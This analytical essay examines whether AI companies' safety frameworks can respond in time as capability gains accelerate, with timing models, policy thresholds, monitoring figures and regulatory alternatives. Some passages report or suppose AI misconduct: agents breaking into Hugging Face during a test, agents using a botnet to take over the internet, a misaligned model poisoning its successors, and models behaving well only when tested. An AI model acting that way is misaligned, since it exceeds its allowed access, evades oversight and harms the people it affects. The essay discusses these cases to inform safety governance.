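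OpenAI's 2025 framework, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, requires testing a model at its most capable settings, with almost no refusals and with the "best presently-available scaffolds" (surrounding software). If OpenAI plans to publish the model's weights, testers should also fine-tune it. The framework correctly describes any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", but its remedy is weak. OpenAI promised to follow new techniques and to "reassess our evaluations as needed", but it set no date for reassessment and no size of gain that would require it. OpenAI announced a rewrite of this framework in August 2026.

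In December 2025, METR found commitments to full elicitation in only seven of the twelve published policies. NVIDIA's policy was one of the five without them. Eight months later, NVIDIA's researchers showed how much a harness can add to the capability of another company's model.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The damage from a late discovery depends on who controls the model. If people can reach it only through the developer's website or programming interface, the developer can read their prompts and the model's replies, block suspicious requests, remove tools or limit how often someone can use it. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic said it would replace a model with a less capable one if faster fixes failed. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a developer that monitors use closely may need a smaller margin, because it can respond when somebody finds a new technique.

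A company that publishes a model's weights can't retrieve the copies if it retests the model a year later and finds that new techniques have made it dangerous. Regular retesting is the frameworks' main remedy, but in this case it only allows the company to warn other people. The safety margin at release therefore has to cover every technique discovered for as long as copies exist. The same is true of a stolen model, except that the developer didn't choose to take the risk.

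OpenAI tried to deal with this when it released its gpt-oss models. It fine-tuned them to estimate the worst that someone else could make them do, which is a much better test than asking the ordinary versions harmful questions. But *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) says that OpenAI "might undershoot maximum capability elicitation". Its specialised training data were limited, and someone could perhaps improve the models further by training them on the weapons documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

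OpenAI still judged the added risk to be small, partly because other models with published weights had similar abilities. This is a reasonable argument for a single release, since a technique that improves gpt-oss will probably improve its competitors too. It is less convincing as a rule for the whole industry. If every company compares its model with the best one already available, many small increases in risk could add up to a large one, even if every company follows the rule.

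### Are such gains modest and foreseeable?

A defender of the frameworks could say that most of these gains are small, and that the large ones aren't a complete surprise. There is decent evidence that most are small. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), changing one instruction about when an agent should stop and hand back control raised average scores on ARC-AGI-3 by between 1.4 and 7.3 percentage points. The agents that did better also cost more to run. Epoch found essentially no benefit from reasoning on about a tenth of the benchmarks it checked, and Davidson and colleagues thought that some tricks, such as taking the most common of many answers, could work only once.

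AI models also cannot yet reliably improve their own harnesses. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models build a harness for ARC-AGI-3, play five games with it and rewrite it twice. The 27 attempts scored from zero to nearly perfect, and rewrites often failed to carry over to new games. But choosing the version that had done best on the practice games raised the gain on unseen games to 4.5 points (confidence interval 0.8 to 8.7). An attacker could select a harness the same way, and would need only one good one.

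A single large gain is enough to use up a safety margin, so the size of the typical gain offers little reassurance. Since 2024, reasoning training and longer thinking have together improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in compute would, and changing the harness has raised more than one model's ARC-AGI-3 score from mediocre to nearly perfect. People could have foreseen that models would benefit from more time to think or a better memory, but it would have been much harder to predict by how much, or when. Even OpenAI, which had designed the features that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, was puzzled at first.

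This record applies to some dangerous capabilities more than others. Most of the large gains are in work that is easy to check, which includes hacking, and larger budgets improved hacking results in the tests by McFadyen and colleagues. Growing a pathogen is harder to check, because an experiment may take days and can fail for reasons nobody understands. A developer should probably allow for larger future gains in hacking than in biology, although a model that controls laboratory equipment would narrow the difference.

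A large allowance can make the alarm go off too early. If Anthropic had added room for another tenfold gain to its original sixfold margin, the alarm would have gone off at one sixtieth of the dangerous level of effective compute. The company would then have spent even longer in Karnofsky's grey zone, with strict safeguards in force and little evidence that they were necessary.

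## AI systems that speed up AI research

Better software and longer thinking make a model more useful, including to the researchers building its successor. If their work goes faster as a result, the successor will arrive sooner and may help them even more. Each doubling of capability could then take less time than the last. Growth would still be continuous, so warning signs could still appear, but developers would have less and less time to respond to them.

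In 1965, I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, people, AI agents, automated tests and computers can together form a loop of improvement, so no program has to rewrite its own code. But AI's growing role in research is not enough to show that this loop sustains itself.

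### When the loop sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) states the condition starting from algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency doubles when a developer needs only half as much training compute to reach the same capability. By one measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between its release in 2019 and 2026.

Suppose efficiency doubles while the number of researchers and the supply of chips stay the same. If researchers then make improvements exactly twice as fast, growth continues at a steady exponential rate. If they make them more than twice as fast, growth accelerates even without more researchers or chips. If they make them less than twice as fast, growth slows unless the company adds researchers or chips.

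How long each doubling of efficiency takes depends on how much the previous one sped up discovery. Each doubling requires twice as much discovery as the last, so if discovery becomes 2.5 times as fast whenever efficiency doubles, each doubling takes 2/2.5, or 0.8, of the time the last one took. If discovery becomes only 1.6 times as fast, each doubling takes 1.25 times as long as the last.

Two effects determine which of these happens. Past progress affects new progress directly, usually by using up the easy ideas. Better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which helps with the research. Cunningham and colleagues express both as elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Growth accelerates by itself if

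*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

Here *a* is the direct effect of existing efficiency on the speed of discovery, *b* is the effect of AI capability on the speed of discovery, and *c* is the effect of efficiency on AI capability.

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, *a* alone is well below 1, so those industries have needed ever more research to keep growing steadily. Studies of software and AI, including a 2025 study by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research organisation Forethought, reached the same conclusion. An intelligence explosion therefore depends on how much AI itself adds.

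### Fifteen percent per point

To quantify the condition, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as three factors whose product must be greater than 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The first factor, the return to research, is the growth of algorithmic efficiency relative to the growth of research effort. Efficiency and effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year, so this factor is about 1. The last factor is how much capability rises as algorithms improve. The index rises about 6.5 points when training compute grows 2.7-fold, and the model assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so this factor is about 6.5. The middle factor is the extra research effort that comes with each point on the index. This factor must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, for the product of the three to exceed 1.

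There is almost no direct evidence on this middle factor. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff had estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. If AI gave no help at the start of this period and a fourfold boost at the end, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent. The product of the factors is then just under 0.6, which means AI is speeding up research, but not enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

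That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. One estimate the paper lists has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year, counting every stage of development. Using that figure and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the threshold from 15 percent to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough. However, Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold boost is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported boosts of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold boost gives about 4 percent per point, which is below both thresholds.

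An average over 16 points could also hide a recent change. If AI's contribution had risen from twofold to fourfold over the last four points, each of those points would have raised it by 19 percent, even though the average over all 16 was still 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Where the loop could stall

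Even if the condition holds for a while, something other than intelligence may start to limit research, such as the supply of chips for experiments. By one estimate, OpenAI spent about 90 percent of its 2024 research compute on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs. A company with a million AI researchers would still have to choose which experiments to run. Nobody knows how much choosing experiments well can make up for having fewer chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to estimate this, which was inconclusive.

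AI might also improve only part of the process. Suppose two stages of training each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing. The total falls by about half, and then progress stops until someone improves the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and think they are likely. Some algorithms also have limited room for improvement. Software that uses a chip at 50 percent of its theoretical efficiency can at most become twice as fast.

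There is some evidence that new algorithms bring larger gains at larger scales, so even a very good idea may help little until a company has enough chips to use it. A slower feedback loop could provide those chips, because better models earn more money, which the developer can spend on more chips.

These limits make an explosion less likely, but they give a safety framework less protection. The framework in the worked example has a margin of two doublings, so a spurt of three would exceed that margin, even if progress slowed down afterwards. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* makes a related criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, that the report's argument misses the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research is fully automated.

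A spurt might also be limited to certain skills. Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration to come first in work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. This again makes hacking a more urgent misuse concern than biology. A developer's cyber safeguards could therefore become outdated within months, while its biological safeguards remained adequate for years.

### The timing condition with shrinking doublings

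With a constant doubling time, a margin of *m* doublings gives the developer *m* × *d* days. If each doubling takes only a fraction *q* of the time of the last, the developer has

*d* × (1 − *q*^*m*) / (1 − *q*) days.

If the first doubling takes 120 days and *q* is 0.8, the second takes 96 days, so the two take 216 days instead of the 240 they would take at a constant pace. A developer that needs 213 days to test, decide and pause still finishes three days before the second doubling is complete. If it also has to build safeguards while development continues, it needs 273 days and finishes 57 days late.

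The difference from steady growth is small at first but becomes enormous for slow safeguards.

| What the developer has to do | Response time | Margin needed at a steady 120 days | Margin needed if doublings shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, decide and pause | 213 days | 1.8 doublings | 2.0 doublings |
| Also build safeguards in 60 days | 273 days | 2.3 doublings | 2.7 doublings |
| Build safeguards in seven months | 423 days | 3.5 doublings | 5.5 doublings |
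| Build safeguards in a year | 578 days | 4.8 doublings | 14.8 doublings |
| Build safeguards in two years | 943 days | 7.9 doublings | No margin is enough |

The last row follows from the formula, because the total stays below 120/0.2, or 600 days, however many doublings are added. Under steady growth, a developer can always make up for slow safeguards by sounding the alarm earlier, but in the accelerating model this doesn't work for any response that takes 600 days or more. Karnofsky estimates that security against governments would take at least that long.

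Faster responses eventually fail too. Suppose there is a series of danger levels, each two doublings beyond the last, and the tests always give warning two doublings ahead. The developer gets 216 days of warning before the first level, 138 before the second and 88 before the third. If it needs 213 days to respond each time, it finishes three days early for the first level and 75 days late for the second.

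The growth model can't hold forever, because it implies that capability would double infinitely many times in less than two years. Limits on chips, electricity, data and the time that experiments take would eventually stop the doublings. But a limit helps the framework only if it takes effect before the AI system becomes dangerous. If acceleration stopped after five doublings, capability would have grown 32-fold in 403 days, instead of the 600 days it would have taken without acceleration.

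### Thresholds for the speed of progress

The frameworks are meant to detect when AI speeds up AI research. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic set a threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either twice as much progress or twice as much output from each researcher. In version 3.1, Anthropic said it meant twice as much progress.

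The clarification makes the threshold much harder to reach. In Anthropic's example, compute triples and algorithms improve threefold in a normal year, for ninefold growth in total. Progress at twice that rate would mean 81-fold growth in a year. Doubling researchers' output would probably achieve much less, because compute would grow no faster and the easier ideas would run out.

A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement if it causes a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time such an improvement took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Anterola and colleagues show that the two definitions are close, since a year at twice the normal rate and three months at five times the normal rate both bring 12 months of extra progress. They therefore propose a common minimum standard for the industry, which a company would reach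 when its progress was at least five times its baseline rate for at least three months.

They tested the proposal on Claude Mythos Preview. The model scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier. That is about 44 points a year, or 2.66 times the baseline of 16 points a year. Mythos would have needed a score of about 175 to cross the threshold, so nearly a year's worth of baseline progress in four and a half months was not enough to cross it.

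The result also depends on the starting point. The rate was 3.3 times the baseline when measured from Opus 4.6, the model in between, but that interval is shorter than the required three months. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* gives a speed-up of 4.28 times if the trend changed at Opus 4.6, but its writer read some of the scores off a chart and wasn't sure of them.

### What it costs to be sure

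A measured rate describes progress that has already happened. Three months at five times the normal rate amount to 15 months of baseline progress, all before the threshold is officially crossed. Anterola and colleagues note that the newest model wasn't available until the end of that period, so it didn't contribute to that progress, and its own effect on research comes afterwards.

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a self-described rough research note, treats AI as very dangerous once it could triple a company's pace of software progress. Its first warning sign, meant to come before that point, is a doubling of the pace. A company would detect this by seeing three years' worth of progress in 18 months, or one year's worth in six months if AI is very likely the cause.

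The accelerating example shows how late such alarms could be. Suppose progress is steady at one doubling every 120 days until it starts to speed up on day 0, and each company compares its progress with the earlier pace.

| Threshold | Baseline progress made while measuring | Day the threshold is reached | Time the next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought: one year's progress in six months | 12 months | 412 | 38 days |
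| Anthropic: two years' progress in one | 24 months | 474 | 25 days |
| Forethought: three years' progress in 18 months | 36 months | 517 | 17 days |
| Anterola and colleagues: five times the baseline for three months | 15 months | 532 | 14 days |

Even the earliest of these alarms comes after about five doublings. By then the pace has roughly tripled, which is what Forethought defines as the danger. The two-doubling margin ran out on day 216.

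A slower baseline helps somewhat. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy compared progress with the pace from 2018 to 2024, when METR's time horizon was doubling about every seven months. Measured against that pace, two years' progress in one would be complete by about day 262, which is much better but still about six weeks too late. By version 3.2, Anthropic was instead comparing progress with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions, which it can only estimate. A company also has to keep its baseline fixed, because a steady acceleration might never reach the threshold if the company compared each year with the year before.

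A company can avoid this delay by acting on a forecast. Anthropic's wording allows this because it covers a doubling that the company observes or expects. For Forethought's second warning sign, which is also predictive, the company would give each new model perhaps ten AI research tasks, chosen so that a model that fails most of them almost certainly couldn't triple the pace of progress. If the model passed, the company would pause, let a small number of employees use it, and run a controlled trial of how much faster they worked.

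Forward-looking tests can still leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, though. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its older threshold for automating research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. An uncertain forecast still seems a better basis for a safety policy than a measurement that would come too late, as long as the company acts when it can't rule out the danger.

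### Who has measured an acceleration

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much AI contributes to its own development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, meaning it did large parts of a task under close direction. It did not work entirely on its own in any area that Anthropic measured.

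*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains how Anthropic measured how much of its internal AI research is automated. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records in July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. Using the model under study as the grader is a little awkward, but the rise in automation is so steep that grading errors are unlikely to explain all of it.

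Automation can rise without a matching rise in speed, because the parts of a process that don't speed up limit the overall gain (Amdahl's law). If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, because Claude writes so much of the code.

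Other evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that AI is getting better at more than writing code. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of decisions in AI research in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for Claude models from 2025. Staff surveys are weaker evidence. METR warned in its review that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers in such surveys.

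OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research compute spent on AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but it didn't give the starting share. In a September post on its progress toward automated research, which Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, OpenAI claimed to have built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. According to Help Net Security, people had to step in during more than half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours. Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew slowly also counts against a large speed-up at OpenAI.

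All of these figures describe how much AI contributes. The best evidence on whether progress has accelerated is METR's autumn review of Anthropic, which put growth since October 2025 at nearly twice its earlier rate. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling. Given METR's caveats and the different baselines, the estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed that threshold. But the confidence interval includes values above and below the threshold, so a company that acts when it can't rule out the danger would have reason to act.

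Outsiders have very little direct evidence of how much AI is speeding up AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks can't show this and that evidence has to come from inside companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly finds that the public evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. It also finds that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out.

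Forecasts don't settle the question either. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These predictions concern different things, and METR's respondents had not seen the figures from the autumn. But even 8 percent is a high chance for a development that would make the timing of most frameworks unworkable.

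### Whether safety work speeds up too

A defender of the incremental approach could reply that if AI speeds up research, it should speed up safety research too, so response times will shrink along with doubling times.

There is already some evidence for this. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown weaknesses in the company's training environments during its September pause. At Anthropic, an automatic monitor checks every action by the company's agents, usually within seconds. Mint reports that the monitor checked more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. People could not have done this checking, with about 30,000 agents at work at any one time.

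How much safety work speeds up will depend partly on how much compute it gets. In one week of July, Anthropic used about 6 percent of its AI research compute for safety. Safety accounted for about 12 percent of the compute used for research that AI carried out. IT之家 reports the company's caution that these shares understate the effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. That caution is fair for the 6 percent figure but less convincing for the 12 percent figure, since an AI agent uses compute whether it is working on safety or on capability.

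Forethought suggests a very different division. Once AI has doubled the pace of progress, a company might commit to using more than twice as much inference compute (the computing that runs finished models) on alignment as on improving capability. Alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, would then get more than two thirds of the total. Forethought is less sure of this measure than of its others, because the line between alignment and capability work is often unclear. It also makes an exception for a company that would otherwise fall behind a less careful competitor, and most companies would probably claim it.

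Even an equal division might not produce equal progress. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where people can check results easily. Benchmark scores show the value of a faster training method, but a method for keeping a model honest is harder to judge, because the model might behave well only during tests or the method might fail on a stronger model. When METR updated its measurements, its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. AI may therefore speed up software security and monitoring a good deal while helping less to determine whether a model can be trusted.

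That question matters even more if AI does the safety research. Forethought worries that a misaligned AI could subtly "poison" the development process so that later models share its goals. A company that uses one AI system to check the next needs a reason to trust the first, and that reason can't come only from other AI systems with the same flaws.

### Steps that take as long as before

In the worked example, building safeguards looks like the hard part and takes 60 of the 273 days. If AI made this work ten times as fast, it would take six days and the total would fall to 219. The developer would still be late, because that is three days longer than the two shrinking doublings take.

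Monthly tests would help much more, cutting the total to 66 days. That is short enough for the first three danger levels in the series described earlier, but the developer would have only 57 days before the fourth. The decision would take 30 of the 66 days, and AI can't shorten it much as long as people have to understand the evidence and take responsibility for the answer.

A company could also let AI make more of the decisions. OpenAI is moving in this direction with automatic shutdowns for severe alerts. Automation works well for stopping something, but deciding that it is safe to continue may require consulting outside reviewers. Forethought points out that employees who think the company is breaking its own rules also need time to speak up.

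Human reviewers can end up seeing only a small fraction of the work that monitoring systems flag. Anthropic's second monitoring system, which examines agents' work after they finish, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and other automatic checks reduce these to about 50 for human review. If the number of agents grows tenfold, the company can run ten times as many automatic checks, but it will need either ten times as many reviewers or a much stricter filter.

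Physical security and law are slower still. If AI could do half of a two-year security project ten times as fast, but the rest, such as installing equipment and vetting staff, took as long as before, the project would still take about 400 days. In the accelerating example, capability would rise 18-fold between California's yearly reviews of company frameworks, compared with eightfold at a steady pace. Cunningham and colleagues warn that courts, regulators and democratic procedures might lag in this way.

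Slow human steps can also hold back capability growth. If code review is Anthropic's bottleneck, progress can't speed up much until the company changes how it reviews code. Cunningham and colleagues include political resistance as another constraint, since local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that shortages of energy and chips could also stall the trend, although Anthropic considers this unlikely.

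There is a real chance that the same human limits will slow both capability growth and the governance that has to keep up with it. But companies have a commercial reason to remove the limits on capability first, and some of those limits, such as code review, are also safeguards. If a company lets an AI system approve its own code, it speeds up work on the next model but loses one of the chances for a person to notice that something is wrong.

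## Alternatives to incremental revision and how far they depend on speed

A company can amend its own safety policy in a month, while a legislature may need years to pass a law. If AI capability outpaces companies' frameworks, it will probably outpace slower kinds of rules too. Supporters of step-by-step revision can therefore accept much of the evidence against the frameworks and still argue that no alternative would do better.

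This reply has good support. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that rules based on a model's characteristics, such as its training compute, may quickly go out of date, and that even a regulator with the power to update them might find it difficult to do so.

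But the reply only ranks the options, and even the best one may not be good enough. With a doubling time of 89 days, the company in the worked example finishes 95 days late, and a legislature that needs two years would finish 552 days late. Finishing less late helps if harm builds up gradually, as it does with online fraud, but it may not help at all if the harm is a single catastrophe.

The ranking also covers only rules that need rewriting as models improve. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a law that regulates large AI developers as companies, an approach already common in American finance and insurance. Such a law might take years to pass, but it wouldn't become outdated whenever developers changed how they build models. The regulator would still have to work out whether each new model was dangerous.

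Legislators could also wait. The Dispatch's *Is AI Moving Too Fast or Is Regulation?* (2025) argues for waiting because early rules may be wrong and there is value in seeing where problems arise. It likens regulation to an investment option that a company can take up later. An option is worth holding only while there is still time to use it, so this argument depends on slow growth even more than the frameworks do.

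### Slowing growth on purpose

Pacing means limiting how fast frontier capability grows so that safety work can keep up. The incremental defence assumes that growth will be slow enough, whereas pacing would make it slow by agreement or by law. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that leading developers could agree to limit growth at the frontier to a certain rate per year.

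Amodei took up the idea in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, after the attack on Hugging Face. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he estimated that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. If capability doubles every four months, that is one and a half to three doublings away.

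Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that democratic governments and industry set limits on the pace of progress, and that the United States negotiate with authoritarian governments, above all China. Anthropic could do only the first alone, and giving evaluators access doesn't slow progress. Competitors would need an exemption from antitrust law before they could discuss limits. Amodei also suggested an international speed limit on AI self-improvement. He thought this was barely achievable and compared it to the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles.

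On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a possible law that would cover only frontier companies. As described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would require companies to assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. It would also have government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and let regulators block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.

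Two of the law's principles deal directly with speed. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop later frontier models, except in safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators would also block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a weaker version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

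### What a 90-day wait adds

A wait doesn't stop research. The company's researchers can carry on with the previous model, so they lose only the extra speed that the new one would have given them. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as before, a wait of *W* days delays the next model by

*W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days,

provided that the researchers don't finish the next model during the wait.

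| Effect of the new model on research | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Five times as fast | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |
| Research can't continue without it | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |

In the accelerating example, each doubling of capability takes 80 percent as long as the last. If a new model arrives with each doubling, each model makes research 1.25 times as fast as its predecessor did. A 90-day wait then lengthens the two doublings between warning and danger from 216 to 234 days. A developer that needs 213 days to test, decide and pause would have 21 days to spare instead of three. A developer that needs 273 days because it builds safeguards while development continues would still be 39 days late.

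METR found that progress at Anthropic had become nearly twice as fast, but the change built up over about a year and several models, so it doesn't mean that *s* is 2. METR attributed around 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentator's blog post.

In the accelerating example, repeated 90-day waits would lengthen the time for five doublings from 403 days to about 470, compared with 600 at a steady pace. The waits would recover about a third of the time lost to acceleration, but the fifth doubling would still take only 64 days. In this example, Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI is right that nothing in Amodei's plan "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026).

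A wait is more effective against the danger Amodei designed it for. If AI systems could build their successors without human help, a 90-day wait would limit them to about four generations a year, and a 14-day wait to 26. Neither rule limits how much each model improves on the last, so a single generation could still exceed the safety margin.

The timing of the wait would also help. The developer in the worked example needs 90 days to decide and build safeguards, so it could have them ready just as the new model started work on its successor, but not in time for the model's other work. A ban on capability research would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face during a test.

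Anthropic's six-week delay amounts to about a third of a doubling if capability doubles every four months and all progress stops. But smaller-scale research continues and offsets part of the delay, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports. Anthropic used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and move dozens of people to security, alignment and monitoring, with well over 100 to follow, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The number of issues is weak evidence of how serious they were, but the staff moves do take resources away from capability research.

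Outsiders can't easily check the delay or the 14-day rule. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original training schedule, and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research. The difference between safety and capability research is often unclear, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more capable. But Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real.

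Regulators would also need a way to recognise a "much more capable" model. OpenAI suggested one on the day Amodei's second essay appeared. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company wants to base thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. A shared measure would make it harder for companies to choose whichever one suits them. But perplexity is an average over a large amount of text, so it could improve smoothly while one dangerous skill appeared suddenly. It also wouldn't measure capability gained from better software around an existing model.

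### Proof of safety before training

Under a capability-threshold framework, a developer can normally continue until a test indicates a concerning capability. Safety cases, which safety-critical industries have long used, reverse the burden of proof. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's September proposal would apply the idea earlier, before a developer continues a frontier reinforcement learning run.

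OpenAI's November proposal has a similar rule for each new capability threshold. According to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026), the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The proposal builds on an essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wants developers to agree in advance on how much monitoring must improve before each threshold.

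A rule of this kind depends much less on speed, because training has to wait for the proof. If a safeguard takes two years to build, developers wait two years to train the model that needs it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes OpenAI's August hold on its largest planned training run, which worked this way on a small scale.

The rule still relies on continuous growth. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the developer has to argue from weaker ones. If a dangerous skill appears abruptly during training, an argument that was reasonable beforehand will be wrong. Repeating the assessment during training would reduce this risk, but only if the developer stopped training each time it could no longer defend its argument.

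The rule could also be very burdensome. During its months in the grey zone on biological weapons, Anthropic would have had to either persuade a reviewer that its safeguards were good enough or stop training more capable models. If such uncertainty lasts as long as Karnofsky expects, the rule might in practice halt that training.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, made a related criticism of Amodei's plan. According to Common Dreams, they argue that regulating models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's future dangers. They fear that AI companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

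They are probably right about the science, but the result depends on whether the regulator requires proof of danger or proof of safety. If nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, a regulator that requires proof of danger will let the company continue, and one that requires proof of safety will stop it. The second regulator would give false assurance only if it accepted weak arguments, though it would be under heavy pressure to do so with a multibillion-dollar training run waiting.

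### A halt or a ban

Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues at MIRI call for an international halt to developing superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Common Dreams reports that the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna wants a ban on self-improving AI.

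A pause requires less detection than any framework. If the limit is an amount of training compute, inspectors only have to work out whether someone is training above it, not whether a model could help a terrorist. A permanent ban on superintelligence is harder to apply, because officials need to recognise a forbidden system before somebody builds it, rather than by testing the finished model.

How long it takes to start a halt depends on politics. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts the votes an AI bill could get in Congress after the Democrats' large victory in November. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats, and he thinks an AI bill could probably reach 60. But President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, 11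 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives would have to join them. If Congress can't override him, capability could double about six times before his term ends in January 2029.

Wiblin expects narrower laws to do better. Congress could, for example, bar companies from training more powerful models until they fix the weaknesses that let foreign governments steal their models. This would be a proof-of-safety rule for a single danger, and it would apply to the safeguard Anthropic found it couldn't build in time.

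A halt also gets harder to enforce the longer it lasts, as the economist Robin Hanson explains in *AI Pause Regs Look Risky* (Overcoming Bias). He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $1,000 in three years. Inspectors who began with a few companies and their data centres would have to watch more and more organisations, and eventually more ordinary kinds of computers. Hanson thinks monitoring on that scale would in effect require a world government.

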